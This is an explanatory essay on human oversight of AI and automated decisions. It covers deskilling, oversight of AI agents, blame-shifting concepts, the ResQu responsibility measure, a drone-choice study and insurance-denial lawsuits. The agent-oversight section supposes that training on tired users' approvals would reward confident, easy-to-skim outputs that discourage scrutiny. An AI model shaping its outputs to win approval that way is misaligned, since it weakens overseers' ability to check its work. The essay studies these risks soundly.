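A doctor who still does most of a job can get out of practice at one part of it, such as noticing a polyp without a prompt. Bainbridge saw this risk in computer advice as well as in full automation. She thought operators who followed advice got no practice at working things out, and might learn little from a display that was too easy to read.

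The effect on skill probably depends on which steps the person still does unaided. Judging every case before seeing the AI's answer should preserve the most skill, because the person practises the whole task. Checking finished drafts gives less practice. Referral by confidence could remove most of the practice, since the radiologist in the earlier example would read only the 200 scans in 1,000 on which the AI had low confidence. She would see few of the ordinary scans from which radiologists learn what normal looks like.

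Very little direct evidence supports any of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence on doctors' unaided performance after using AI, and leaves out the Norwegian trial. Neither study had a group that reviewed AI output, so they can't show which arrangement is better. A fair comparison would randomly assign doctors to output review, judgement support or no AI for a year, and test them without AI at the start and end.

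### Overseeing AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee it.

The overseer is usually also the user, who is trying to finish a task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but programmers who rely on them get less practice at understanding the code.

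Poor oversight could also affect later models. Developers use people's approval to train AI, and tired users may approve anything that reads smoothly. Training would then reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next users would see even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to let users record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want agents to group related actions for review and ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, with software checking the rest. They want employers to have staff regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between tasks and enforce breaks. Employers should also drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the agent's output.

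They also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, people may have stopped reading. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers might also learn to leave a page open for longer without reading it.

This position paper does not test the proposals on people overseeing agents. Some of its evidence of mental decline is weak, such as programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Asking for a person's view first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Regular work without AI seems the most promising proposal for preserving skill, because it restores the practice that automation removes. It would also show the employer whether skills were declining.

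### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who has lost the skill to catch an error may still take the blame for missing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of her examples, though a Paris court has since held the companies responsible.

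The writer Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. For example, when an airline cancels a flight, passengers can complain to the gate staff, who did not make the decision and cannot change it.

In Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*, Doctorow applies both ideas to people who review AI decisions. He suggests that governments under pressure to cut costs may find it convenient to have operators to blame. Green similarly complains that oversight shifts responsibility away from the people who chose the system. For example, an agency could tell a benefits applicant that a caseworker made the decision, while the caseworker blames the computer.

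Defenders of review can reply that a named reviewer is still better than none, because somebody has to answer for the decision. A reviewer who could lose a professional licence might also refuse to sign a decision that an automated system would have issued.

Naming the reviewer on a decision makes sense if they have enough time and authority to refuse approval. Otherwise, it may only distract attention from the manager who set the pace of work. An organisation could reduce this problem by also naming the executive who chose the system and decided how long reviewers could spend on each case.

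### Measuring the person's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much a person contributes to the outcomes. This contribution, called *causal responsibility*, is distinct from the duties in the person's job description.

Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that is certain has an entropy of 0. If p is the chance of a yes, the entropy is

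H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Where the person has the final say, their responsibility is

H(final decision, given the machine's output) / H(final decision)

The person's share is the proportion of the uncertainty about their decisions that remains once the machine's output is known. It is 0% if the person always copies the machine and 100% if their decisions have no connection with its output.

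Suppose a reviewer never makes a mistake. She confirms every correct answer from the machine and changes every wrong one. Half of the cases should get a yes, and the machine is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Before anyone sees its output, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the machine is right 90% of the time, her decision matches its output 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is

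−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore 47%, and it shrinks as the machine improves:

| Machine is right | Errors she corrects in 1,000 cases | Her share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 81% |
| 90% | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 10 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1% |

She does her job perfectly in every row, but a better machine leaves her less to decide.

Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon system whose human operator makes mistakes but uses the machine's advice rationally. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the operator has to authorise each attack or can only veto it, as long as there is enough time to respond. Putting a person in the loop therefore does not guarantee that they have much influence.

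The model also predicts behaviour fairly well. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Its predictions correlated strongly with the share of responsibility people took and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

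A larger share of responsibility is not always better, since a reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The share is an average over many cases, so a small one does not excuse a particular mistake. A doctor with an 8% share may have had every chance to stop the one error that killed a patient. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for a single past event, which are better suited to judging a case like this.

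### Feeling responsible for a drone

People can also feel more or less responsible than they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Some people could choose from all six, while for others an AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. The available actions always included a right one, except in the last video, when every action led to a crash.

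People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. They also felt they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash. But people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Everyone held the AI's developer responsible to a similar degree.

Faas and colleagues conclude that an AI can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided it leaves them a meaningful choice. But in this experiment, removing options improved people's decisions only when only one option was left. That version was close to output review, because people could only accept or reject the AI's choice. They rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

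People who had a choice of actions felt more responsible after the last crash than people who had none, even though nobody could have prevented it. A company could exploit this by leaving a useless second option on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make the person seem responsible without giving them any real control. The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might respond differently.

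### Health-insurance denials

American health insurers have faced accusations that their doctors do little more than sign claim denials. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared treatments with the diagnoses Cigna accepted for them, and doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it checked claims only after patients had received treatment.

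At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the report is right, the software settled almost every case and the doctors' share of responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure was close to zero. Cigna could still point to a doctor's signature on each rejection. A law that required only a signature would not change this, though California's requires more.

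A lawsuit filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of cutting off payment for older patients' post-hospital care using nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions, which would make it support for human judgement. But STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which would have left staff little room for their own judgement.

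The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. The error rate for all denials may be lower, because people with strong cases probably appeal more often. The figure still suggests that many patients who did not appeal may also have had good cases.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the patients can argue that it broke this promise by using an algorithm to make them. The following month, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx to continue. Neither judge decided whether the insurer had done what the patients alleged.
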